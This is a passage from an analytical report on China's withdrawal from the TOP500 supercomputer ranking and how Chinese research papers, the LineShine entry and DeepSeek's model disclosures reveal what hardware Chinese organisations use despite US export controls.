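Dongarra's accounts don't fully match The Next Platform's either. He told Ling in 2023 that the Chinese "have not run the benchmarks", but The Next Platform had reported completed Linpack runs two years earlier. He may have meant that nobody had sent him any results. The stories about motive in VOA, the South China Morning Post and the Wall Street Journal all rely on Dongarra, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

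Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, thought early on that it was unclear whether there was an order from the top. She pointed out in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* that some Chinese universities were still sending data to ranking organisations in June 2022. The unchanged total of 173 that month supports her, and none of these reports cites a written instruction. An order may have covered only the national centres at first, or officials may have relied on informal warnings that universities and companies felt freer to ignore.

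### Whether the fear of controls explains the timing

Military secrecy is a poor explanation for the change in 2019, because the Chinese machines with the clearest military links had been in the ranking for years. NUDT entered Tianhe-2 in 2013. In 2018, after American officials had tied NUDT's computers to nuclear weapons work, it still published the speed, processors and core count of the upgraded version. The 2019 Sugon machine belonged to a civilian academy.

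Adding Chinese organizations to the Entity List in 2015 did not stop China from disclosing its supercomputers either, at least at first. China later submitted TaihuLight, a faster machine than any before it, to the TOP500 and openly described its Chinese processor, partly to boast that the American restrictions had failed. TaihuLight's builders were not yet on the Entity List, and the machine used no American chips, so Washington had no chip supply to cut off.

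In 2019, by contrast, Chinese technology companies had just seen how much damage a listing could do, because the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List that May. Sugon also had a lot to lose. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told VOA that Sugon had relied on Intel processors and Nvidia accelerators. Even the chips it turned to afterwards, from its affiliate Higon, used a processor design with American roots. In the disclosure rule, L was large and Δp had just increased.

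Since the decision came before Sugon's listing, it can't have been meant to retaliate for that listing or to hide purchases that the listing had made illegal. If export controls prompted the decision, it was through fear of new ones. The same is true of the exascale machines in March 2021, although the military institutes behind both designs, NUDT and the Jiangnan Institute, were already on the Entity List. The companies and centres that still had reason to fear being listed included Phytium and the national centre in Wuxi, which were both added in April.

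Silence about their machines did not keep any of these organisations from being listed. The committee listed Sugon four days after a ranking that omitted its best machine, and it listed Phytium and the Wuxi centre before the two exascale machines could have appeared in a ranking. American officials evidently had other sources of information. But Chinese decision-makers could not have known in advance what those officials already knew, so the listings don't show that they were wrong to expect silence to help, let alone that they had some other motive.

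What happened after April 2021 fits the theory less well. Once the builders of the exascale machines were on the Entity List, the threat of a listing should have mattered much less to them, and they might have been expected to publish, but they never have. TOP500 (2026) noted that LineShine was still the only big new Chinese machine in November 2026.

Dongarra called his suggestion about TSMC a guess, but it would explain this continued silence, since even a listed owner has a lot to lose if its chips come from a foreign factory. A TOP500 entry names the processor, from which an expert might work out which factory could have made it.

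A standing instruction from Beijing would explain the silence equally well. American sanctions would still be the original cause, but Chinese officials would decide how long the silence lasted, and they could keep the instruction in place long after it had stopped protecting the machine that prompted it. If the TSMC explanation is right, owners should publish once they can get their chips from Chinese factories, whereas under an instruction they would stay silent until officials withdrew it.

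Fear of export controls is a weaker explanation for the withdrawal of small machines. The October 2022 controls on supercomputers start at a theoretical peak of 100 petaflops, and the typical Chinese entry ran at about 2. A company that was not on the Entity List and submitted a cluster of ordinary Intel processors would have told American officials very little that they could act on. Such companies kept submitting machines for a while, which is why the Chinese total could keep rising after Sugon was added to the Entity List. Nearly all of them had stopped by 2023, for reasons that are much less clear and that no insider has explained.

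### Rival explanations

Some of The Next Platform's sources thought China held back its exascale results in 2021 to avoid losing first place too quickly. The American machine Frontier was due that November, so a Chinese machine entered in June seemed likely to lead for only one edition. Frontier was late and did not appear until May 2022. The argument is odd in any case, since a short time in first place is better than none. Tianhe-1A led for a single edition, in November 2010, and is still remembered as the first Chinese machine to top the list.

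China's return to the TOP500 gives the theory some support, though. The machine it returned with led its nearest rival by about 21%, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), as we would expect from a government that publishes only clear victories. If the theory is right, some of the silence between 2022 and 2025 was due to Frontier and its successor El Capitan, and would have happened without export controls.

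The Next Platform also relayed a suggestion, which it considered a little far-fetched, that China expected the United States to dominate the ranking for years and left so that first place would mean less. The ranking did lose some of its authority. But this theory fits poorly with the anonymous testimony about trade frictions, and it doesn't explain why China held back a machine in 2019 that, according to sources, would have ranked first.

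A hardware shortage is a more serious alternative explanation for the smaller machines. Hsiao attributes much of the decline after June 2023 to the American listing of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March of that year. The number of Inspur systems in the ranking fell from 43 in June 2023 to 11 in November 2024. But China's total fell by 71 over the same period, so even if every lost Inspur system was Chinese, those losses would explain less than half of the drop. A listing also doesn't remove machines already in the ranking. At most it stopped Inspur from building or submitting replacements, and Dongarra had noticed the lack of new Chinese machines two years earlier.

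Chinese companies also had enough suitable chips to enter the ranking. Until October 2023 they could legally import Nvidia's A800, which kept the A100's 64-bit speed, and a couple of hundred A800s would have been enough for a place on the June 2023 list. Later chips made this much harder. The H20, which Nvidia designed to satisfy the export rules, is weak at 64-bit arithmetic, and a company would need at least 2,900 of them to match the slowest machine on the November 2026 list. Some Chinese clusters are therefore probably missing from the ranking because of the rules, not because anyone hid them.

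The most important comparison is with American companies, many of which also stay off the list. ServeTheHome calculated that six to eight of Nvidia's standard eight-H100 servers were enough for a place in June 2023. Nvidia was selling H100s as fast as it could make them, yet only four of that edition's 44 new systems used them. ServeTheHome concluded that Nvidia's biggest customers did not care about the TOP500. Its *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) found that large AI systems and Chinese domestic systems were both still missing.

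The gap has since become enormous. 翁 cites estimates by Epoch AI that the world has more than 15 million H100-equivalents and that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. The 500 machines on the November 2026 list have a combined Linpack score of 19.6 exaflops, which fewer than half a million H100s could match. American companies occasionally submit a system, such as Microsoft's Eagle, which is in seventh place according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). But the list covers only a small part of what they own, even though export controls give them no reason to hide their systems.

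The move to AI has reduced submissions everywhere. In 2018 more than a quarter of the list was new in each edition, by ServeTheHome's count. ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2021 Our New Systems Analysis AMD Wins Big* (2021) counts 58 new systems in June 2021. There were only 27 in November 2026, the fewest ever. China's withdrawal accounts for part of this decline, since China once supplied so many of the entries. Old Chinese machines have also stayed on the list longer than they otherwise would have, because fewer new systems have displaced them.

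The absence of Chinese internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent from the TOP500 therefore needs no special explanation. They do much the same work as the American cloud companies and are just as uninterested in Linpack. Their absence would be evidence that sanctions had made them secretive only if they were clearly more secretive than their American counterparts, and the ranking can't show that.

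National supercomputing centres build machines for scientific simulation, the work that Linpack was meant to represent, and centres outside China have kept submitting. The American national laboratories entered Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, Japan entered Fugaku, and Germany entered JUPITER. China's centres had been just as keen to submit until 2018. A worldwide loss of interest can't explain why only they stopped. Fear of new American restrictions remains the best-supported explanation for their withdrawal, though nobody who took the decision has confirmed it publicly.

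## What Chinese papers, national lists and the LineShine entry reveal

While China's fastest computers were missing from the TOP500, Chinese scientists kept publishing research that used them. A paper about a very large simulation has to describe the computer that ran it, so outsiders could learn from these papers much of what a TOP500 entry would have contained.

### OceanLight and Tianhe-3 in scientific papers

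The Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for achievement in high-performance computing, makes this kind of disclosure hard to avoid. Entrants state how much of a machine they used, how fast their program ran and at what precision. The 2021 prize went to a team that included staff of the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi, which had been on the Entity List since April of that year. The team had simulated a quantum computer on the machine that outsiders call OceanLight, the successor to Sunway TaihuLight.

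In *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), Liu, Liu and colleagues reported that their largest run used 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, or 41,932,800 cores in total. They named the processor (the SW26010P), drew its layout and gave the size of its memory. Their program ran at 1.2 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, and at 4.4 exaflops when they used 16-bit numbers for part of the work. They published no Linpack score.

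Readers could still work out the machine's theoretical peak. Liu and colleagues mention that a third of a processor can do 4.7 trillion calculations a second (4.7 teraflops), so a whole processor can do about 14 teraflops and the machine's 107,520 processors about 1.5 exaflops.

Calculating the speed from the chip's design gives nearly the same answer. *New Sunway*, an outsider's reconstruction of the machine, lists 384 cores for calculation, each running at 2.25 billion cycles a second with a 512-bit vector unit, which holds eight 64-bit numbers. If the unit can multiply and add all eight in one cycle, it does 16 calculations per cycle, which comes to 13.8 teraflops per processor and 1.49 exaflops for the machine.

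The Gordon Bell figures started an argument over whether OceanLight was an exascale computer, a term that refers to performance in 64-bit arithmetic. Anonymous sources had put its Linpack score at 1.05 exaflops. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* asked how a machine could reach 1.05 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic but only 1.2 in 32-bit, when processors usually handle shorter numbers faster.

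The gap may arise partly because Linpack is easy to run near full speed, while most scientific programs reach a smaller share of a machine's peak. The Sunway chip may also be no faster at 32-bit precision than at 64-bit. *New Sunway* cites one paper that gives about 14 teraflops at both precisions and another that gives 27.6 teraflops at 32-bit. The quantum simulation would have reached about 80% of the peak if the first figure is right and 40% if the second is, and either is possible.

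Later evidence also suggests that OceanLight is an exascale machine at 64-bit precision. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper on simulating reactor steel, gives its 64-bit peak as 1.5 exaflops. A Linpack score of 1.05 exaflops would be 70% of that peak, which is ordinary for a machine of this size (El Capitan's figure is 64%). The score still depends on unnamed sources, but Chinese scientists have documented hardware that could achieve it.

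Tianhe-3's performance is less certain. David Kahaner, who founded the Asian Technology Information Program, told a conference in November 2021 that it had scored 1.3 exaflops on Linpack out of a peak of 1.7, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*. He had heard this only two days earlier. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* gives a peak of 1.6 exaflops and "more than 110,000 nodes", each built around an MT-3000 processor that does up to 11.5 teraflops. These figures are consistent only if the machine has well over 110,000 nodes, because 110,000 processors would give a peak of about 1.27 exaflops and reaching 1.6 would take about 139,000.

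Outsiders had also described the machine's hardware differently. In 2021 they thought it combined a Phytium processor with a separate accelerator, and Tom's Hardware placed it in Guangzhou. The Next Platform found a later request to buy computing time that mentions a Tianhe machine with MT-3000 processors in Tianjin. These could be two machines or one. Even OceanLight goes by different names. *TensorMD* (2023) calls its processor the SW39000, though the core count and memory match those of the SW26010P. *New Sunway* gives the machine's location only as "maybe" Qingdao.

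The papers may also help identify the Sugon computer that Chinese decision-makers kept out of the June 2019 ranking. ORISE, one of the machines in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, uses processors and accelerators from Hygon, the Sugon affiliate that appears on the Entity List as Higon, and has a theoretical peak of 200 petaflops. If this is the Sugon machine, the sources who claimed more than 200 petaflops in 2019 were probably quoting a theoretical figure. But Data Center Dynamics relays a claim by HPCwire, a trade publication, that two Chinese machines scored about 260 and 315 petaflops that year before they were withdrawn from the list, and ORISE could not have reached either score with a peak of 200.

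This evidence doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation, that sanctions made Chinese centres more secretive. A careful owner would withhold the core count, but the team in Wuxi published OceanLight's exact count seven months after the centre's listing. Keeping the machine out of the TOP500 did little to hide its size from American officials, who could read the paper. It may have done more to avoid publicity, since a new world number one makes headlines and a paper on quantum circuits mostly reaches specialists. An instruction from Beijing might also have covered rankings but not research. Outsiders could still only guess which factory had made the chips, which Dongarra thought was the sensitive point.

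### China's own Top 100

Chinese computer scientists also publish a domestic ranking every year, the China HPC Top 100, which, like the TOP500, uses Linpack. It omits OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Recent editions include other large machines that were never listed in the TOP500, but they often give only the type of owner, such as a supercomputing centre or an internet company, so readers can't tell which organisation could be blacklisted.

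The omission of the exascale machines from China's own list is evidence against the idea that China left the TOP500 to make a Western ranking matter less. If that had been the aim, China would have had good reason to promote its own list and put its best machines at the top. The missing names are weaker evidence of fear of sanctions, because ordinary commercial secrecy could explain many of them.

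### What the LineShine entry disclosed

In June 2026 the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen entered LineShine in the TOP500, where it ranked first. The entry lists a Linpack speed of 2.198 exaflops, a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops, 13,789,440 cores and a power draw of 42.2 megawatts. El Capitan, the previous leader, draws 29.7 megawatts. Every core in LineShine's LX2 processors has built-in units for matrix arithmetic, and the machine has no separate accelerators.

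*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the machine in detail, down to the number of blades in each frame. But Dongarra writes that the exact processor model, the manufacturer and the fabrication process are "not stated".

His details are enough to count the chips. Each node has two 304-core processors, or 608 cores. Dividing the total of 13,789,440 cores by 608 gives exactly 22,680 nodes, or 45,360 processors. At 60.3 teraflops per processor, they would have a combined peak of 2.735 exaflops, which agrees with the TOP500 entry.

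The Linpack run is consistent too. Dongarra reports that the centre solved a system with 37,647,359 unknowns. The equations would fill about 11.3 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory, and solving them at the stated speed would take four and a half hours. Somebody could have invented numbers that agree, but inventing the research based on LineShine would have been harder. Scientists submitted 14 such papers for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, and six became finalists.

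The unnamed factory made at least 45,360 LX2 processors. Each contains two computing dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the cores), so at least 90,720 dies worked. The factory must have made more, because some dies always fail and a centre needs spares. Dongarra's report doesn't give the die size, manufacturing process, failure rate or production period, which an analyst would also need to estimate how many AI chips the same factory could have made.

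Published accounts give different sizes for the machine. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, call 20,480 nodes "the full machine", and Tom's Hardware uses the same figure in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) gives "over 20,000" nodes, and *CerebroSim* (2026) gives 22,680. Dongarra describes more than 90 cabinets of 256 nodes each. TechRadar, in *Forget GPUs, China unveils 2 exaflops supercomputer using only CPU*, reported an announced total of 47,000 processors in 92 cabinets.

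| Basis | Nodes | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest runs in the April 2026 research | 20,480 | 40,960 |
| TOP500 core count | 22,680 | 45,360 |
| 90 full cabinets | 23,040 | 46,080 |
| 92 full cabinets | 23,552 | 47,104 |

The most likely explanation is that the centre installed about 92 cabinets but did not use all their nodes in the Linpack run, and that scientists ran their programs on a smaller, rounder number of cabinets. If so, the entry understates the installed total by about 4%. That matters little for judging Chinese computing power, but inspectors checking a declaration would need an explanation for the 1,744-processor difference between the two counts.

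The papers were also a better guide to LineShine than the press. In January, *Matrix-PIC* (2026) described an "LS pilot system" whose LX2 processors had "over 256 cores", ran at or above 1.3 GHz, and had a matrix unit for 8-by-8 blocks in each core. A unit that multiplies and adds all 64 elements in a cycle does 128 calculations, so a reader could estimate the chip's speed at 43 teraflops or more. By April, Zhou and colleagues had reported full-scale runs and exact core counts.

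That spring, Tom's Hardware's *China plans CPU-only exascale supercomputer with 47,000 domestic processors* called China's claims "at best dubious" and doubted that the machine would be running within five years. The site's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* reported 2.4 million cores, about a sixth of the number in the TOP500 entry. That many LX2 cores would peak at less than half an exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, so the 1.54 exaflops in the title must refer to lower precision.

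### Why the Shenzhen centre published

The Shenzhen centre, on the Entity List since 2021, seems to fit the disclosure rule's case of a listed owner that uses Chinese chips, has little to lose by publishing, and does so. Ma's Global Times report, *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (2026), calls the machine "fully domestically developed". LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, also directs the national centre in Guangzhou, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026). The Guangzhou centre is also on the Entity List.

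An earlier plan would have left the Shenzhen centre much more exposed. In 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics, the centre expected to receive a two-exaflop machine from Sugon the following year, with Hygon processors based on technology licensed from the American company AMD. The 2019 listings had put that technology out of reach, and Kahaner expected a delay. Dongarra dates the start of LineShine's hardware development to 2023. So the controls probably delayed an exascale machine in Shenzhen and helped to replace it with one whose owner could publish its details more safely.

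This is a weaker test of the theory than it appears, because the theory's prediction depends on who made the LX2, which has not been confirmed. Tom's Hardware infers by elimination that it was the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. If a foreign factory made the chip, the theory predicts that the owner would have hidden the machine, so LineShine would count against it. The same question arises over the memory, because the processors carry about 1.5 petabytes of the high-bandwidth memory that BIS restricts, and Dongarra names no supplier.

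The centre published the speed but not who designed and made the chip, which fits the prediction that owners hide suppliers before they hide performance. Tom's Hardware reports that Jon Peddie Research, a market analysis firm, attributes the chip to Huawei, and the software that Zhou and colleagues used includes KML, a Huawei mathematical library. Naming Huawei would add little to its risk, since it is already on the Entity List, but a factory that still needs foreign equipment and spare parts might have more to lose. A careful owner might also hide the core count and power draw, but these reveal less when the chip is a custom design that outsiders can't match to a known product.

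American observers focused more on what China hoped to gain. Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that LineShine's speed did not surprise him but its submission did, and that China evidently wanted recognition. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation said in the same story, carried by The Standard (2026), that China was "hoping to convince the world export controls are useless" while people ignored the details.

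On Goodrich's reading, China could benefit from disclosure in a way an ordinary owner would not. If a domestic machine at number one weakens support for export controls, China gains from publishing it even without interest from customers or scientists. Publication does not prove that this was the aim, and the Shenzhen centre did not respond to Reuters. With LineShine, publishing became both more beneficial and safer for China, so this case alone can't show which change affected its behaviour.

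If their reported scores are right, OceanLight would have ranked only fifth and Tianhe-3 only fourth in June 2026. Their continued absence is therefore equally consistent with a policy of publishing only winners and with Dongarra's suspicion about a foreign factory.

Tom's Hardware mentions another possible reason, a report that LineShine's developers used no public money, which would have made disclosure less politically risky. It gives no source for the report, and the claim seems odd for a machine in a national supercomputing centre.

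### How little it says about AI

We can infer very little about China's position in AI from LineShine's rank. Its 22,680 nodes have a combined 16-bit peak of 10.9 exaflops. An H100 does about 990 teraflops at that precision, so the machine equals roughly 11,000 H100s. At 8-bit precision, Dongarra's total of 40.2 quintillion operations a second equals about 20,000 H100s. (Multiplying his figure for a single node by the number of nodes would give 22,000.) LineShine therefore has about 1% or less of the AI computing power that analysts think China has, and less than a tenth of the computing power of the H20s that China legally imported.

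LineShine's benchmark results show the same weakness. It came fourth on HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack that does most of its calculations at low precision, with 7.92 exaflops. That was 3.6 times its normal Linpack speed, whereas El Capitan was about nine times faster on HPL-MxP than on normal Linpack, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The other machines ahead of LineShine on this test, Aurora and Frontier, also have separate accelerators.

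Company machines are much larger. Goodrich thought LineShine would not make the top five if the big American cloud companies submitted theirs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, found that Colossus, the computer Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Colossus opened with 100,000 H100s, which together have about nine times LineShine's computing power at 16-bit precision.

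So Goodrich is right that the entry does not show the controls on AI chips to be useless. But it does show that China could obtain at least 90,000 large, working dies of its own design and connect them into a machine that runs well at full scale. Chinese AI chips require much the same skills. The entry does not show whether the dies were also made in China, which is the question that bears most directly on the controls.

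### What has followed LineShine

ServerNews reports that the China Telecom cloud system that joined the list in November 2026 combines Hygon processors with C588 accelerators from the Chinese designer MetaX. It adds that Hygon's chips had last appeared in a new entry in 2018. The owner's willingness to name both suppliers is some evidence against a general rule that owners of Chinese machines must hide their suppliers.

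A much bigger machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), has stayed off the list. Zhou and colleagues ran their program on CNIS and LineShine, both exascale computers. CNIS has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 45,056 in total. Each accelerator has a peak of 32.7 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, which gives a combined peak of almost 1.5 exaflops. A normal Linpack result would be around one exaflop and would probably put CNIS in the top six.

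The paper names LineShine's processor and network but describes the chips in CNIS only as "64-bit CISC-based server processors" and "SIMT-based GPGPU accelerators". The processors are almost certainly x86, the family that Intel and AMD make, and TechRadar notes that China's only domestic suppliers of x86 processors are Hygon and Zhaoxin. The accelerators run software compatible with AMD's, as Hygon's accelerators in ORISE do. Hygon is therefore the most likely supplier of both.

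*TokaGLINT* (2026), a paper on fusion reactors, is even vaguer, referring only to "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer". But that machine's accelerators have the same speed, memory and number of computing units as those in CNIS, so it is probably the same machine or a closely related one.

CNIS matters more for AI than LineShine. Each of its accelerators does 470 teraflops at 16-bit precision, and the whole machine peaks at about 21 exaflops. That is nearly twice LineShine's peak and equivalent to about 21,000 H100s. Lu Yutong, who designed LineShine and collected its award in Hamburg, co-wrote the paper.

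## What Chinese companies say and do not say about their AI chips

Chinese AI companies disclose details of their hardware in technical papers, stock-exchange filings and calls with investors. Most of this disclosure is voluntary, because no ranking or prize committee requires it. The most disputed case is DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou. Its models rivalled the best American ones in early 2025, yet it reported using surprisingly few chips. This meant that either the export controls had not held it back much or it had more chips than it admitted.

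### DeepSeek's account and the claims against it

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI for trading. The company has acknowledged having 10,000 A100s that it obtained before the controls, as Kahn reports in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (2025). Engineers at the two companies described a cluster of that size in a 2024 paper, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*.

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, was unusually specific about the hardware used for training. It gave the chip (the H800), the number of chips (2,048) and the total time (2,788,000 chip-hours). Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited the total time in testimony to a House committee. At the usual estimate of $2 per chip-hour, the training would have cost about $5.6 million. With all 2,048 chips running, it would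 have taken 57 days, which is plausible. DeepSeek could publish these details fairly safely because the H800 was legal to ship to China until October 2023.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it "can't talk about" because of the export controls. He did not explain how he knew. Scale AI sold training data to DeepSeek's American competitors, so he was not a neutral source.

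The research firm SemiAnalysis published a similar number a week later, but for a different mix of chips. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They thought about 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, and that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. If the other 30,000 were all H20s, the whole stock would be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, roughly half of what Wang claimed. Most of the stock would also have been legal, since only the H100s would suggest a breach. Perhaps not even all of those would, because Patel and colleagues believed the chips were in several places.

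In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the export controls. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than 50,000.

The next claims concerned Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information's unnamed sources said that data centres outside China installed the chips, passed inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. In February 2026 an unnamed American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official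 would not say how the government knew.

| Claim | Source | Evidence made public | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s from before the controls | DeepSeek | A paper describing the cluster | None needed |
| V3 trained on 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek | Chip-hours that fit the model's size | The computing power complied with the rules |
| 50,000 H100s | Wang | None | The same |
| About 50,000 Hopper chips of mixed types | Patel and colleagues | A partial breakdown | The same |
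| "Large volumes" of H100s | US official, June 2025 | None | DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s |
| Smuggled Blackwells | The Information, December 2025 | Accounts from unnamed sources | No evidence seen; the scheme seemed "farfetched" |
| Blackwells in Inner Mongolia | US official, February 2026 | None | Declined to comment |

### Why outsiders cannot settle the dispute

Most of these claims could be true at once. DeepSeek has described particular training runs and one old cluster, but it has never published a full inventory. The 2,048 chips it reported for V3 would be about 4% of the 50,000 Wang said it had, so both figures could be accurate.

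The figures for V3 can't show which Hopper chip DeepSeek used either, because an H800 calculates as fast as an H100 and the chip-hours would be similar for both. V3's design is better evidence. Its engineers sent each piece of text to at most four groups of eight chips because the connections between chips were limited. They would have had less reason to do this if they had trained the model on H100s, which have faster connections than H800s.

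Nvidia's denials of large-scale smuggling are weak evidence, because the company depends on access to foreign markets, would be embarrassed by such smuggling, and can't easily follow a chip that one customer resells to another. In November 2026 Nvidia expanded its compliance programmes to better oversee how buyers deploy and access its products, which suggests that its earlier oversight had gaps. American officials may have better evidence, but publishing it could expose their sources.

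DeepSeek may also have kept quiet for a reason that had little to do with sanctions. The original paper on its R1 model, from January 2025, gave no figures for computing power. Patel and colleagues argue that DeepSeek left them out because they would have undermined its reputation for doing a lot with a few chips. When *Nature* published a revised version that September, DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s at a cost of $294,000. These figures covered only the last stage of R1's training, which started from the V3 model.

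### What DeepSeek stopped disclosing

DeepSeek released its next major model in April 2026. The paper describing it, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives ample detail on almost everything except the training hardware.

| Detail | V3 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each piece of text | 37 billion | 49 billion |
| Training text, in tokens (word fragments) | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training chip | H800 | Not given |
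| Number of chips | 2,048 | Not given |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | Not given |

The V4 paper doesn't name the training chip in its sections on infrastructure and pre-training, where a reader would expect to find it. But they mention a program that relies on a feature Nvidia introduced with Hopper, so at least some of the work ran on Hopper or newer chips. DeepSeek also tested a method of speeding up communication on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, but doesn't say which it used for training.

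Another hint is that DeepSeek removed V3's limit on how many groups of chips could receive each piece of text when it designed V4. The faster connections in Blackwell systems would explain the change. But the new communication method gets much of its speedup from sending data while the chips are calculating, which might have let DeepSeek drop the limit even on its old H800s.

DeepSeek also did not need Blackwells to train V4-Pro. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as V3. At V3's efficiency, this comes to around 8 million H800-hours, or about five weeks on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had. V4-Pro's capability is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek had better chips.

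The published model provides much stronger evidence. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and their exact pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of the pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by Will DePue, recovers these traces and searches for the chip that would have produced them. The traces in V3 match Hopper, and those in both versions of V4 match Blackwell.

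DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time. Given how many patterns the search covered, chance alone should produce a match of at most about 8 standard deviations. For the six Chinese models whose matches pointed to Blackwell, the strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. DePue also reproduced the starting numbers of V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, on physical Blackwell chips.

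This is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, as the American official had alleged nine months before. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on them, since a developer could create the starting numbers on one machine and train the model on another. It also can't show where the chips were. If they were in Inner Mongolia, somebody broke the export rules, but until November 2026 DeepSeek could generally have rented the same chips abroad without anyone breaking the rules. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that officials were also worried about purchases by overseas subsidiaries.

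The method cannot settle the older dispute over whether DeepSeek trained V3 on legal or illegal Hopper chips, because the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same fingerprint. That dispute is no closer to being resolved than it was in January 2025.

### Which chips companies name

The models that Unemployment Labs examined mostly fit the prediction that companies afraid of sanctions will name only the chips they could buy legally. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading developer, both named the H800 as the training chip for earlier models. The analysis lists no disclosed training chip for any of the six models that match Blackwell. However, the sample is small, and the analysis also lists no disclosed chip for the last Hopper models from MiniMax and Ant Group.

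Other companies give partial descriptions. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on "AI ASIC superpods", a phrase that rules out Nvidia without naming a supplier. Ant Group's March 2025 paper *Every FLOP Counts* compares five chips under the names Device A to Device E. Device D does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of memory. Those figures match both the H100 and the H800, so readers can't tell which of the two it is, or whether it was legal to import.

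Commercial secrecy doesn't explain DeepSeek's choices very well. DeepSeek gave away V4's architecture and the finished model, which would teach competitors more than the name of the training chip would. A company that mainly feared its rivals would probably have kept the architecture secret and worried less about naming the chip.

DeepSeek talks much more freely about Huawei's Ascend chips. In December 2026 it released the software it uses to run its models on them and claimed that its own service had shown they could meet the highest standards, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026). It also published a performance comparison between Ascend and a competing product it did not name, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026). The competing product handled incoming text three times as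 fast per card and brought in 318 yuan an hour, compared with Ascend's 118. The revenue figure suggests that DeepSeek also sells computing time on the faster product.

At least one other group of Ascend users is similarly open. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on further training of the V4 models, names the hardware, an Ascend SuperPOD, in its full title.

American sanctions alone don't easily explain this openness, since naming Ascend chips also carries some risk after BIS's warning about them in May 2025. But naming them pleases Beijing, which wants companies to use Chinese chips, while admitting to a dependence on Nvidia displeases it. The desire to please Beijing and the fear of Washington would both lead DeepSeek to name Ascend and say less about Blackwell.

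DeepSeek's next model, V5, may help show why the company left out the chip count and hours for V4. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report of the plan, which was based on industry sources. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028, partly because it can't buy enough computing power elsewhere. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend and publishes the chip count and hours, it left them out for V4 because of the particular chip. If it still withholds them, a general turn towards secrecy becomes more likely.

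### Huawei's chips and its stockpiles

Huawei says a lot about how fast its chips are and very little about how it makes them. In September 2025 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, announced the performance and launch dates of new Ascend chips up to 2028, and said that Huawei had developed its own high-bandwidth memory. He did not say which factories would make the chips or how many they could produce.

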